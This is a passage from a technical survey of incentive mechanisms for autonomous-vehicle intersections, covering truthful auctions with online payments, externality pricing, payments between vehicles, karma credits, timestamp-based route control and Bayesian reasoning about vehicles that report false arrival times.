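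Suppose three vehicles are waiting, each takes one second to cross, and their values of time are five, three and two cents per second. The manager sends them in that order. The first delays the other two by a second each and pays $3 + 2 = 5$ cents, the second pays two, and the third pays nothing. If the second vehicle exaggerated its value and went first, it would save a second worth three cents but pay five cents more. If it understated its value and went last, it would pay two cents less but lose a second worth three. The general proof covers this case as long as no other vehicle arrives.

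Later arrivals can make lying profitable. Suppose A and B are both waiting, and A's value of time is two cents per second while B's is three. One second from now, vehicle C will arrive with a value of ten. If A is honest, B crosses first, then C, and A waits two seconds at a cost of four cents. If A claims a value of four, it crosses first and saves a cent, because its payment is based on delaying B by one second and so comes to three cents.

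The payment is too low because C also overtakes B. Without A, B would have crossed immediately, but now it waits two seconds, which costs it six cents. If the manager charged A six cents, A would do better to be honest and wait. A mechanism like the one from 2019 is therefore incentive-compatible only in the static sense, as Rey and colleagues point out.

### Pricing delays to vehicles that have not arrived

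Rey and colleagues designed a mechanism that includes these later delays. A vehicle declares its value of time once, when it reaches the front of its lane. The manager sends the front vehicles across one at a time, starting with the highest declared value. A vehicle whose true value of time is $v^*$ chooses the declaration $v$ that minimises

$$C(v) = v^* W(v) + P(v),$$

where $W(v)$ is its expected wait and $P(v)$ its payment.

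To calculate the wait, the manager uses the probability $p$ that a vehicle fills an open place at the front of a lane in the next second, and the share $F(v)$ of vehicles that declare less than $v$. It models the intersection as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a given vehicle, the state consists of the number of other lanes with a lower bidder at the front and the number of empty lanes. The remaining lanes have higher bidders at the front, and the vehicle crosses when no such lanes are left.

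Each second, the highest bidder crosses and leaves its lane empty. In that lane and any lane that was already empty, a vehicle bidding more than $v$ arrives with probability $p(1 - F(v))$, one bidding less arrives with probability $pF(v)$, and none arrives with probability $1 - p$. A vehicle bidding less than $v$ stays in place until the vehicle bidding $v$ has crossed.

In the example that Rey and colleagues give, the intersection has three lanes, $p$ is one third, and values of time are spread evenly between five and ten dollars an hour. A vehicle declares seven dollars and finds one higher bidder and one lower bidder. It waits a second for the higher bidder to cross. The chance that another higher bidder immediately takes that place is $\tfrac13 \times 0.6 = 0.2$, in which case the vehicle is back where it started. So

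$$W = 1 + 0.2\,W, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25 \text{ seconds}.$$

#### The payment and the proof

The payment has two parts. For each lower bidder already waiting, the vehicle pays that bidder's value of time multiplied by the extra time the bidder can expect to wait. In the example, the vehicle takes only one second to cross, but the expected extra wait is 1.93 seconds because newcomers may overtake the lower bidder in the meantime.

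The second part covers vehicles that arrive later. By declaring slightly more, a vehicle stays ahead of newcomers whose values lie just below its new declaration. Any time it saves by raising its declaration at $v$ therefore comes from vehicles that value their time at about $v$, and the payment rises accordingly:

$$\frac{dP}{dv} = -v\,\frac{dW}{dv}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dC}{dv} = (v^* - v)\,\frac{dW}{dv}.$$

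Because the expected wait $W$ falls as the declared value of time $v$ rises ($dW/dv < 0$), the total cost $C$ falls until $v$ reaches the true value $v^*$ and rises after that, so a vehicle does best by declaring the truth. The same reasoning applies to overtaking a vehicle that is already waiting. Each second saved is worth $v^*$ to the overtaking vehicle, but for that second it pays the value of time of the vehicle it passes, which is higher than $v^*$ if it could pass only by exaggerating its bid. Rey and colleagues take this argument from Dolan's 1978 work on priority queues.

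The next table applies the model to a vehicle whose true value is seven dollars an hour. The lower bidder's value is six dollars, which matches the published waiting times, and the higher bidder's is set at eight. Costs and payments are in cents. The static payment covers only the vehicles already waiting, with an assumed delay of one second each.

| Declared value per hour | Expected wait | Cost of waiting | Static payment | Total | Online payment | Total |
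|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 dollars | 3.65 s | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 7 dollars | 1.25 s | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 8.50 dollars | 0 s | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The vehicle gains by exaggerating under static payments but does best to tell the truth under online payments. Rey and colleagues give the honest vehicle's payment as 0.45 cents instead of 0.47, apparently because they left out the charge for later arrivals with values between six and seven dollars, even though their formula includes it.

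The exaggeration in the table saves only about 0.02 cents, or less than a dollar a year for a car that makes ten such crossings a day. The penalties for lying under online payments are just as small, so they would hardly deter an owner who likes to go first.

#### A million vehicles at four lanes

Rey and colleagues simulated a million vehicles at a four-lane intersection, with an arrival probability of 0.25 per lane each second. Under static payments, vehicles with a high value of time could lower their total cost by declaring an even higher one, as in the table above, although the paper's introduction warns of bids below the true value. Under online payments, honest declarations gave the lowest average total cost in almost all cases.

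The simulations also support the explanation that static payments overlook later arrivals. The static calculation almost always underestimated how long vehicles would wait, and the error grew with traffic. The Markov chain's predictions were off by an average of at most about 0.05 seconds, even for the lowest bidders.

When traffic differs between lanes, the manager needs to know each lane's arrival rate. Rey and colleagues tested lanes with arrival probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Payments based on the average of 0.25 made truthful reporting the best choice only in the lane with that arrival probability. Payments from a model that tracks each lane separately made it the best choice in all four. These payments are higher in quiet lanes, because a vehicle from a quiet lane is more likely to delay new arrivals from busy ones.

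The detailed model is slow for large intersections. It took just under 0.1 seconds per vehicle with four lanes, more than ten seconds with six and over 1,000 seconds with eight. The simpler model still took less than 0.1 seconds with eight lanes.

#### What the vehicle no longer reports

The manager can detect when a vehicle reaches the front of its lane, so the vehicle doesn't have to report a time. This avoids the problem of private arrival times in scheduling theory, but it removes the desired passing time from the mechanism. The model assumes that every vehicle wants to cross as soon as it gets to the front. B could not report that it would rather cross at 24 than at 20, or agree to a compromise in which both vehicles adjust their speed well before the line.

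A vehicle's priority also doesn't depend on how many others are stuck behind it. Suppose a car whose occupant values time at seven dollars an hour is alone in its lane, and a car with a value of six has five cars behind it, each with a value of ten. The manager sends the lone car first, although this holds up six people whose combined value of time is 56 dollars an hour. The mechanism therefore maximises social welfare, as Rey and colleagues say it does, only if the cars farther back don't count. Rey and colleagues left these cars out of the bidding because it seemed hard to guarantee that those behind would benefit from paying for the car in front.

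Rey and colleagues believed theirs was the first truthful intersection auction to allow for future arrivals, but *Traffic Light Scheduling, Value of Time, and Incentives* (2018) had already extended a payment scheme to changing traffic and concluded that each car does best to report its value of time truthfully. The 2018 scheme schedules traffic lights, whereas Rey and colleagues let vehicles cross individually.

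Suriyarachchi and colleagues also state that honest bidding is each vehicle's best strategy in changing traffic. Their system takes 1.16 milliseconds on average with more than 10,000 vehicles an hour. The payment in their formula depends only on bids already made, and they interpret it as the risk of taking a particular turn, not as money. A vehicle's priority depends on its speed, its distance and how long it has waited, all of which a sensor could measure. The result therefore has little bearing on whether passengers would report their urgency honestly.

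### Liao's comparison of three payment rules

Liao compared first-price and second-price payments with a new externality payment in a simulator that represents the vehicles' paths through the intersection. The externality payment builds on the economist Zakharenko's truthful mechanism for two lanes merging into one. Liao gave up the proof of strategy-proofness to handle intersections of any shape.

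To calculate a vehicle's payment, the manager works out which lane would have won the auction without it. Suppose the vehicle is alone in its lane and takes two seconds to cross. Without it, the winning lane would have been one whose vehicles have a combined value of ten cents per second and whose front vehicle takes three seconds to cross. All the other vehicles have a combined value of three cents per second. The vehicle makes the lane that would have won wait two seconds, but it saves the others one second because they wait two seconds instead of three. Its payment is therefore $10 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 17$ cents. Liao's full formula adds an estimate for vehicles that arrive during the wait.

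A vehicle's payment can be negative, because a vehicle with a short path may help others more than it harms them. Liao didn't want people to make trips just to collect money, so the manager adds up a vehicle's payments as it leaves the intersection and charges nothing if the total is below zero. As a result, some vehicles don't pay their exact externality.

The table shows the average cost per vehicle, including payments, in the simulation's units of value. The columns differ in which vehicles can win an auction together.

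| Payment rule | One vehicle | Several from one lane | One from each of several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 74.9 | 69.2 | 10.1 |
| Second-price | 73.8 | 68.2 | 9.3 |
| Externality | 82.1 | 77.8 | 5.7 |

All three rules choose the winner in the same way, and every vehicle in this test reported truthfully, so with the same traffic the vehicles would cross in the same order at the same times. The differences within each column therefore come from how much the vehicles paid, not how long they waited. This weakens Liao's interpretation of the 5.7 as a sign that externality payments work best when several lanes can move at once.

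Liao's test with one dishonest vehicle is more relevant to incentives. On average, the vehicle lost more by misreporting under the externality payment than under either of the other rules. The margins of error are wide, so the result supports the new rule only weakly.

### Sharing an avoidance manoeuvre

The payments above determine who goes first. Vehicles can also bid over how much each must change course, much as A and B divided eight seconds of deviation between them. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) presents such an auction for robots on a collision course.

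Each robot has a path it would like to follow. When the robots' current plans would break a safety condition, a computer calculates the total correction $S$ that would restore it. The robots involved then bid for "avoidance credit". If robot $i$ wins a share $c_i$ of the credit, it has to provide

$$\Delta_i = \frac{(1 - c_i)\,S}{\sum_j (1 - c_j)}$$

of the correction. With two robots, one that wins 70% of the credit makes 30% of the correction. The corrections always add up to $S$, so the bids decide how the robots share the manoeuvre but not how large it is.

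Each robot bids a price per unit of credit and the most credit it wants. The computer gives credit to the robots with the highest prices first and charges each robot the value that the others lose because it takes part. The robots revise their bids in turn until none wants to change its bid. Corbin and colleagues rely on earlier auction theory to show that truthful bidding is best. A bid is truthful if its price matches what a little more credit would be worth to the robot at the amount it requests. The robot still chooses that amount strategically, based on the others' bids, so this is a narrower kind of honesty than reporting its full preferences.

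In the experiment, four small robots drove at ten centimetres per second. Robot 1 met each of the others in turn. All four started with the same preferences, but the software multiplied the value a robot placed on credit by eight after each encounter. Robot 1 won 50% of the credit in its first encounter, 71% in the second and 92% in the third. The next table compares the total corrective turning with that of a standard controller that minimises the sum of squared corrections.

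| | Standard controller | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 5.20 rad | 3.40 rad |
| Robot 2 | 1.61 rad | 1.66 rad |
| Robot 3 | 1.71 rad | 2.15 rad |
| Robot 4 | 2.18 rad | 3.46 rad |
| Total | 10.70 rad | 10.66 rad |

The robots kept a safe distance under both controllers, and the auction spread the work more evenly without increasing it. Robot 4 turned slightly more than robot 1, although it had met only one other robot. A multiplier other than eight would have divided the work differently. Corbin and colleagues had no robot bid falsely, so the experiment tests the sharing of corrections but not the incentive to be honest.

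At an intersection, the method would also need to account for how hard vehicles can brake. Corbin and colleagues have yet to guarantee that a robot can physically make the correction the auction assigns it. A robot also bids at the start of an encounter, which commits it to a percentage of the total correction before that total is known.

### When the manager has the wrong arrival rates

The online payments rely on the manager's estimates of how many vehicles will arrive and how urgent their trips will be. Rey and colleagues suggest that the manager could learn both from past traffic. The estimates need to be accurate, because in their test with unequal lanes, vehicles could gain by lying in all three lanes where the manager used the wrong arrival probability. Traffic can change suddenly, for instance when a football match ends, so the manager's estimates would often be somewhat out of date.

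The manager can count arrivals with a camera, but it can learn values of time only from what vehicles declare. A single car has almost no effect on the statistics on these values. A manufacturer whose cars make up a third of the traffic could have them understate their values wherever it loses little by doing so. The manager would then underestimate the urgency of later arrivals and charge too little for delaying them.

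### Owners with several vehicles

The proof that truthful reporting is best assumes that each vehicle cares only about its own cost, which is not true of vehicles in a fleet. For example, one company might own the first and last of the three waiting vehicles, which have values of five, three and two cents per second. If the company reports both values honestly, the first vehicle pays five cents, two of which are for delaying the last. If it reports the last vehicle's value as zero, the order stays the same but the first vehicle pays only three cents.

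The honest company is charged for that delay even though it already bears the cost of its own vehicle's wait. The manager can fix this by treating the fleet as one participant and charging it only for delays to other owners' vehicles. The company then pays three cents without having to lie. But the manager has to know which vehicles have the same owner, and a company might benefit from hiding this if it could secretly coordinate its vehicles.

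### Collusion

Separate owners can also agree to lie. In the example with desired times of 20 and 24, vehicles that report truthfully cross at 16 and 28, and each pays 16. If A instead reports 16 and B reports 28, they still cross at those times. But their reports no longer conflict, so the manager charges nothing and each vehicle's total falls from 32 to 16.

Strategy-proofness prevents a vehicle from gaining by lying on its own, but two vehicles may still gain by coordinating their lies. It does make this agreement hard to keep. If B reports 28 as agreed but A goes back to reporting 20, the vehicles cross at 18 and 30, so A's total falls to 8 and B's rises to 40. Two strangers would have good reason not to trust each other, but two manufacturers whose cars meet repeatedly could each retaliate if the other broke the agreement.

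This collusion costs the road authority money but does not change the schedule. Other agreements let the lane with the lower total value go first. Suppose two cars in one lane each value going first at 20 cents, and a car in another lane values it at 50. Honest bids total 40 cents against 50, so the two cars lose. If both bid 60, they win with 120. Under Liao's rule, a vehicle pays nothing if its lane would have won without its bid. Either bid of 60 beats 50 on its own, so both cars cross first for free.

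Neither car could profit from overbidding alone. If only one of them bid 60 cents, their lane would win with a total of 80, but without that bid it would have lost by 30. The car would then pay 30 cents for something it values at 20. Both cars have to overbid for the lie to work, but cars with the same software in the same lane could do this without negotiating.

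## Trades, karma credits and adjusted timestamps

Auctions and externality payments can leave drivers as a group worse off if the operator keeps the money. In one alternative, vehicles that go first pay those that wait. Other proposals replace money with credits or change the crossing order without charging anyone.

### Paying the vehicles that wait

In *Pay for Intersection Priority*, Lin and Jabari start from an existing crossing order, such as one with the newest arrival last. Each vehicle reports its value of time, and the manager looks for the order that saves the most time, weighted by these values. Vehicles that would cross sooner in the new order pay those that would cross later, and the rest take no part in the trade.

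The payment comes from a transferable-utility game, in which players can pass value to one another as money. The payers act as one player and the receivers as the other. Each side can accept the new order or insist on the old one, and if they disagree, the manager tosses a coin. Neither side has to accept less than it would get on average from the toss. The solution picks the order with the highest total value and splits the gain over that average equally between the two sides.

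Let $G$ be the value of the time the payers save and $L$ the value of the time the receivers lose. Compared with the coin toss, switching to the new order gives the payers an extra $G/2$ and costs the receivers an extra $L/2$, so together they gain $(G-L)/2$. For each side to get half of this, the payers must hand over

$$P = \frac{G + L}{4}.$$

Suppose vehicle A is ahead of vehicle B in the old order. As in the auction example, whichever goes second waits four seconds. Waiting costs A one cent per second and B five cents per second. With $G = 20$ and $L = 4$, B pays A six cents to go first. The table shows each vehicle's cost in cents, including the payment.

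| | A first, no payment | Coin toss, on average | B first, B pays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B's cost | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Both vehicles are four cents better off than with the coin toss. Both also do better than in the old order, but this is not guaranteed. If A's value of time were three cents, it would lose 12 cents by waiting and receive only eight. The receivers get full compensation for losing their old places only if $G$ is at least three times $L$, because the game gives a vehicle at the front no more right to its place than a coin toss would.

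Lin and Jabari simulated a four-way intersection with three lanes on each approach. With trading, most vehicles were better off on average than under first-come-first-served ordering by request time, and the gains grew with traffic. Second-price auctions left the average vehicle worse off in light traffic, because the winners paid the operator. Trading worked less well when fewer vehicles took part.

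### Lies that improve a trade

The price depends on both reports, so each side can try to shift it in its own favour. In the example, B could report two cents per second instead of five and still go first, but pay three cents instead of six. A could report four cents per second instead of one and receive nine cents instead of six. If both did this, A would appear to be in more of a hurry, no trade would take place, and B would wait at a cost of 20 cents.

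Exaggeration can also force a trade that should not happen. Suppose A's value of time is five cents and B's is four, so A should stay in front. If B claims six, the manager swaps them and charges B 11 cents for a place worth 16 cents to B. B gains five cents, while A loses time worth 20 cents and receives 11.

Lin and Jabari's mechanism is not strategy-proof, and truthful reporting is not an equilibrium when the vehicles know each other's values. They offer no proof of truthfulness, only a simulation with 1,200 vehicles an hour in which one vehicle reported a false value of time while the others were honest. That vehicle tended to lose by lying, and it lost more as its report moved further from the truth. When they removed the payments, the vehicle always gained by exaggerating.

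These results are averages over many encounters, so they do not contradict the examples. A vehicle that always exaggerates sometimes pays too much for a place, and one that always understates sometimes misses a place it wants. In the examples, B profits by choosing its lie to suit A's report. The simulation did not test lies chosen this way, and it did not let the other vehicles adapt.

Another experiment tested a vehicle that stops in its lane to collect money for letting cross traffic go first. It lost both money and time at every value of time tested, from 1 to 40 dollars an hour. The cars stuck behind it made its approach more valuable, so the manager gave that approach priority more often and the blocking vehicle had to pay.

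### Objections to buying priority

Trading keeps the money among drivers, but B still goes first because its passenger would pay more, which may only mean the passenger is richer. Lin and Jabari warn that auctions can widen the gap between rich and poor for this reason. Under their scheme, a poorer driver at least receives something for waiting, though the richer one still tends to cross first.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such objections have held back road pricing. The economist William Vickrey developed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan did not start charging drivers for congestion until January 2025. Opponents argued that it would hurt small businesses and people in the outer boroughs who rely on driving, and the peak charge fell from a proposed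 $15 to $9. Toll lanes on American highways have met less resistance because drivers can use the free lanes beside them, but critics still call them "Lexus lanes".

Doing without money makes it harder to get honest reports. Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Hylland about single decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If participants may have any preferences, a rule that is strategy-proof and never chooses an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for no one must be a random dictatorship, which picks a participant by lot, perhaps with unequal chances, and chooses that participant's favourite outcome. The theorem does not apply to Moulin's rule for sharing a deviation because that rule allows only single-peaked preferences.

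Repeating the decision can also discourage drivers from exaggerating their urgency. Suppose drivers compete for priority on two days, each has one token to spend, and half of them can have priority each day. Priority is worth one point to a driver on a relaxed day and four on an urgent day, and each kind of day is equally likely. A relaxed driver who spends the token on the first day gains at most one point. Saving it is worth 1.25 points even if everyone else saves theirs, because the driver then has an even chance on the second day of getting priority worth 2.5 points on average. The driver therefore has no reason to pretend to be in a hurry on the first day.

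### Credits for yielding

Karma extends this idea to an endless series of crossings. It is a non-tradable credit that a vehicle earns by yielding and spends to go first. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for self-driving cars because two cars that meet at an intersection will probably never meet again. The car that yields can't count on the other to return the favour, but it can spend the karma it earned to go ahead of a different car.

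When two vehicles meet, each bids a whole number of credits, up to the number it has. The higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other, and a coin toss settles ties. No vehicle can hold more than a set maximum, which was 12 in the simulations, so the winner gives only as much as the other can accept. For example, if A has seven credits and bids five, and B has ten and bids two, A goes first but gives B only two credits, because that brings B to the maximum of 12. The total number of credits stays the same, and no operator takes a share.

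A vehicle in no hurry should bid zero, because waiting costs it nothing and may earn it credits. An urgent vehicle has to weigh this crossing against later ones. With urgency $u$ and $k$ credits, it chooses the bid $m$ that minimises

$$\rho(u, k, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[c + \alpha\,\theta(k')\right],$$

where $c$ is the cost of waiting at this crossing, $k'$ is the number of credits the vehicle has afterwards, and $\theta(k')$ is the cost it can expect at later crossings with that many credits. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers the vehicles it might meet and their bids. The factor $\alpha$ runs from zero, for a vehicle that ignores the future, towards one.

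Suppose an urgent vehicle has six credits and would lose three points by waiting. A bid of three would win 70% of the time and a bid of six 90%. Bidding six lowers the vehicle's average loss at this crossing from 0.9 points to 0.3, but it spends 3.3 more credits on average. The vehicle should keep those credits if they would save it more than 0.6 points later. If $\alpha$ is zero, it bids all six credits.

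### Computing the equilibrium

The best bid depends on how other vehicles bid and how many credits they hold, and both depend on their own calculations. Censi and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium by repetition:

1. They start with a guess at how vehicles bid for each combination of urgency and credits.
2. From this they work out how credits move between vehicles and how many vehicles hold each amount in the long run.
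3. They calculate the expected future cost of holding each amount.
4. They find better bids given these costs, move the guess part of the way towards them, and repeat.

In the computation, vehicles at first choose their bids almost at random, then gradually favour the better ones. If the process converges, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but convergence is not guaranteed. In practice it reached the same solution from different starting points, though Censi and colleagues do not fully trust their results for $\alpha$ of 0.9 or more.

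The simulation had 200 vehicles and ran for 1,000 days, with a one in ten chance that a vehicle met another on a given day. At each meeting, a vehicle had a one in two chance of being urgent, and an urgent vehicle that had to wait received a three-point penalty. Choosing who waits by coin toss gives an average penalty of 1.5 points per meeting. A central planner who can see which vehicle is urgent halves that to 0.75, because an urgent vehicle has to wait only when both are urgent.

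With $\alpha$ at 0.85, karma was almost as efficient as this planner. For all values of $\alpha$ above 0.4, it was also fairer than the planner, in that total waiting costs varied less between vehicles. Under karma, an unlucky vehicle accumulates credits and can win later, whereas the planner does not use past waits. When vehicles ignored the future, karma did much worse, though still better than a coin toss.

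Censi and colleagues also tested a rule in which urgent vehicles bid one credit and all others bid zero. These bids truthfully show which vehicles are urgent, but they are not an equilibrium, and the equilibrium bids were more efficient for $\alpha$ of 0.4 or more. An equilibrium bid depends on the vehicle's credit balance as well as its urgency, so it is not a direct report of urgency.

As in Rey and colleagues' mechanism, a vehicle does not report when it would like to cross, so A and B could bid over who goes first but could not arrange a compromise such as crossing at 16 and 28. The model assumes that every meeting delays exactly one vehicle by a fixed amount and that all vehicles are urgent equally often.

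It also assumes that vehicles meet at random, so an owner cannot choose how often to earn credits. In practice, an owner could send an empty car around town to earn credits by yielding to everyone, then spend them on an urgent trip.

### Sharing the credits among everyone

Later designs weaken the incentive to drive around for credits by changing who receives them. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) leaves the payment and redistribution rules to the designer. In the version Elokda and colleagues analyse in their 2025 overview, all winners pay the lowest winning bid, and the total is redistributed to all users in fixed proportions. If the shares are equal, a driver who stays at home receives as much as one who yields all day.

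When there is only one kind of priority to bid for, users with equal shares of the credits get priority equally often in the long run. A driver who is rarely in a hurry can save credits for the days that matter. But a nurse often called to emergencies gets no more priority than a retired neighbour unless the designer gives the nurse a larger share, which means deciding whose needs matter more.

Elokda and colleagues defend this kind of fairness with long-run Nash welfare, the product of every user's average gain over a benchmark, such as having no priority system. If a driver multiplies all their reported urgencies by ten, the product becomes ten times as large for every possible allocation, so the exaggeration doesn't change which allocation is best. A planner who adds up urgencies instead would reward the exaggeration. In their example of priority lanes in the morning rush hour, such a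 planner never admits drivers whose urgency is always moderate, because enough other drivers are always more urgent.

A karma equilibrium can provably maximise long-run Nash welfare under a balance condition, which holds, for instance, when priority is so scarce that users get it only in their most urgent moments. Without this condition, the allocation that maximises Nash welfare may give some users less than an equal share, and those users could gain by claiming to be urgent more often than they are. The equilibrium may also not exist. If a few users want only something that hardly anyone else bids for, they keep receiving more credits than they spend, and prices never settle.

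The truthfulness result is only approximate. It applies to a version in which users report their urgency and a computer bids for them, and it requires so many users that none noticeably affects the price. At a crossing with two vehicles, one of the two bids is the price. The result may suit a motorway lane with thousands of users, but it doesn't show that A and B would be honest with each other.

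People may also bid less skilfully than the theory assumes. In an experiment, *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) found that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped bidding. The total gain was smaller than the equilibrium prediction. A similar system already distributes donated food in the United States, where food banks bid for deliveries with "shares", and the shares they spend are redistributed among all of them at the end of each day. According to Elokda and colleagues, the food banks spend few shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce, much as a vehicle saves credits for urgent trips.

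### Karma against a deadline rule

*Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (Elokda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares karma with a rule that relies on reported times. It studies a charging station, where users have private deadlines and urgency, as they do at an intersection. Every hour, the cars at the station bid for the available chargers. The winners pay their bids, and everyone shares the payments equally, whether or not they are at the station.

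One alternative is first-come-first-served, by arrival at the station. Another, earliest-deadline-first, gives priority to cars that report the earliest departure times. It meets every deadline whenever that is possible, but it assumes that drivers truthfully report their deadlines and the charge they need.

In the simulated working day from 7:00 to 19:00, the station could charge either a third or a quarter of all users at once. A quarter of trips were urgent, and an hour's delay to one of these counted nine times as much as an hour's delay to an ordinary trip. Cars waited longest past their deadlines under first-come-first-served, less under karma and least under the deadline rule. But karma had the lowest average delay when weighted by urgency, because it greatly reduced the waits of urgent users.

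The comparison gives the deadline rule an advantage because Elokda and colleagues did not simulate false deadlines. A driver who has to leave at five could gain priority by claiming to leave at one, and the same incentive leads B to report an earlier passing time than it wants. However, karma bids can reflect urgency, which the deadline rule ignores even when everyone is honest. Karma's lower cost therefore shows the value of accounting for urgency, but not how much harm false deadlines would do. A comparison with a scheduler that knows the true deadlines and urgency would separate these two effects.

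The karma results are also approximate. An equilibrium exists in this model, but Elokda and colleagues stopped computing it after 1,000 rounds, which took about 48 hours. Vehicles at an intersection would therefore need bidding rules computed in advance. In the charging study, software would also bid for the user, because few people would want to bid every hour.

### Delaying timestamps to change routes

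Kosay and colleagues note in *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* that artificial credits may have limited value outside the system that issues them. They propose a system without money or credits, in which a planner changes the timestamps on vehicles' requests before each intersection uses them to set the crossing order. If a vehicle sends a request at second 100 and the planner adds 30 seconds, the intersection treats the request as if it had arrived at second 130. The change depends on the vehicle's route, which gives drivers a reason to avoid roads where they would add most to congestion.

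The model assumes that a changed timestamp adds a constant to the average time needed to pass an intersection. For intersection $v$ and route $p$, the cost is

$$k_{vp} = u_{vp} + c_v(f_v),$$

where $f_v$ is the traffic through the intersection, $c_v(f_v)$ is the usual crossing time at that level of traffic, and $u_{vp}$ is the planner's adjustment. A positive adjustment delays the vehicle and a negative one lets it through sooner. The cost of a route is the sum of these costs and the travel times on its roads.

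#### The equilibrium between routes

Drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route in use has the same cost and no other route has a lower one. Kosay and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if costs are continuous and never fall as traffic increases. There may be several equilibria, but they all have the same total cost.

The proof uses a potential, like the one for driving decisions. If $f_p$ is the traffic on route $p$ and $u_p$ the sum of the planner's adjustments along it, the potential is

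$$\Phi(f, u) = \sum_e \int_0^{f_e} c_e(x)\,dx + \sum_v \int_0^{f_v} c_v(y)\,dy + \sum_p f_p u_p,$$

where the first sum covers the roads $e$. Adding a little traffic to a route raises the potential in proportion to that route's cost. The potential therefore falls whenever drivers move to a cheaper route, and it reaches its minimum when none of them can find one. Its shape is convex, so it has no separate low points with different total costs. This allows the planner to predict the total cost of each set of adjustments without guessing which equilibrium drivers will reach.

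In a small test network with three routes, 17% of drivers took a shortcut that slowed everyone down. Under the best plan, only vehicles that used the shortcut would be delayed. This threat led everyone to avoid it, so no driver was actually delayed, and the average cost fell from 2 to 1.87, the lowest possible.

#### Results for Sioux Falls

The larger test used a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections and 76 road links. The table gives total travel time in millions of minutes. The efficiency gap is the difference between the traffic pattern that results when drivers choose for themselves and the best possible one.

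| | Total travel time | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 8.04 | 0% |
| Delays of up to 30 seconds | 7.89 | 51.3% |
| Delays of up to two minutes | 7.84 | 71.1% |
| Best possible | 7.75 | 100% |

The 71% reduction applies to a small gap, so total travel time falls by about 2.5% with delays of up to two minutes and about 1.9% with delays of up to 30 seconds.

Even this result depends on the additive model. Kosay and colleagues tested the model in a detailed simulation of one intersection, moving the timestamps on one route by up to ten seconds in either direction. The average crossing time shifted by a roughly constant amount across traffic levels, as the model predicts. But to keep vehicles in order, they shortened a delay whenever another vehicle followed closely. If the next timestamp was seven seconds later, the delay could be at most six. That rule would rarely allow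 a two-minute delay in busy traffic. The citywide calculation adds the chosen delays to the cost of each route without simulating timestamps.

The scheme avoids the equity objection to tolls, since a rich driver cannot buy an earlier timestamp. However, it cannot account for urgency, so everyone on a route faces the same delay, including a driver who is late for surgery and one who has no other way to get home.

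### If a driver backdates the request

Suppose vehicle A is on a route with a 30-second delay and sends a crossing request at second 100, while vehicle B is on a route without a delay and sends its request at second 110. The planner adds 30 seconds to A's timestamp, making it 130, so B goes first. If A can write its own timestamp and knows about the delay, it can put 70 on the request. The planner then changes this to 100, and A goes first.

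If all drivers cancel the known delay in this way, they return to their original routes, and total travel time in Sioux Falls goes back to 8.04 million minutes. But drivers would have no reason to stop there. B could also backdate its request by 30 seconds, to second 80, and regain first place. If the system capped backdating at 30 seconds, everyone would use the full allowance, and the planner's delay would again decide the order between A and B. Without a cap, each could keep naming an earlier time than the other.

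Kosay and colleagues do not discuss backdating. They describe timestamps as part of the requests that roadside units collect from vehicles, and usually use the term for the request time. They do not say that the roadside unit records this time with its own clock. Their definition of a timestamp also covers reported times, which only the vehicle can supply.

The roadside unit can use its own record of when a request arrived as the request time. A could then cancel the delay only by sending its request 30 seconds sooner, and the unit could prevent this by accepting requests only from vehicles that have entered a fixed zone. The unit cannot use its clock to check reported passing times, because A can name an earlier time in a message that arrives on schedule.

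A driver could also lie about the route. The planner may need to know where a vehicle is going next, and Kosay and colleagues mention that it can identify whole routes if vehicles report their plans truthfully. A vehicle heading for a discouraged road could name a different one to avoid the delay at this intersection. The planner can prevent this by basing adjustments only on the roads a vehicle has already used, which the roadside units can track, but it must then treat vehicles alike until their routes separate.

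## Vehicles that send false information, and ways to check reports

Payments, credits and the manager's own clock remove some reasons to lie, but not all. Some researchers therefore assume that some vehicles will send false information and study how the other vehicles should respond. Other researchers look for ways to detect false information.

### How much doubt justifies driving on

In a Bayesian game, players don't know everything about one another. The private facts about a player, such as when it will really arrive, make up its type. Each player picks the action with the best average outcome for itself, given how likely it thinks each of the other players' possible types is.

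Suppose vehicles A and B approach an intersection without a manager. A is due to enter at second 10.0, and B broadcasts that it will enter at 9.9. B's report may be true, or B may be on course for 10.5 and have sent a false time to make A brake. If A yields, it loses three seconds. If A drives on, it loses nothing when the report is false, because B brakes, but it loses ten seconds when the report is true, because both vehicles have to brake hard.

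Let $q$ be the probability that B's claim is false. By driving on, A loses $10(1-q)$ seconds on average, so yielding is its best reply only while

$$10(1-q) > 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 0.7.$$

A should drive on once it is more than 70% sure that B is lying. If driving on when B's claim was true led to a crash, and a crash counts as 1,000 seconds as in the game of chicken, the threshold would be 99.7%. A lie is therefore more likely to work when a mistake would be more dangerous, because A must be surer that B is lying before it drives on.

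A's doubt should match how often vehicles really lie. Suppose one vehicle in five in B's position is early. If every late vehicle claimed 9.9, 80% of these claims would be false, and A would drive on. If no late vehicle did, A would believe every claim, and late vehicles would gain by lying. In equilibrium, late vehicles lie about 58% of the time, which makes exactly 70% of the claims false:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.583}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.583} \approx 0.7.$$

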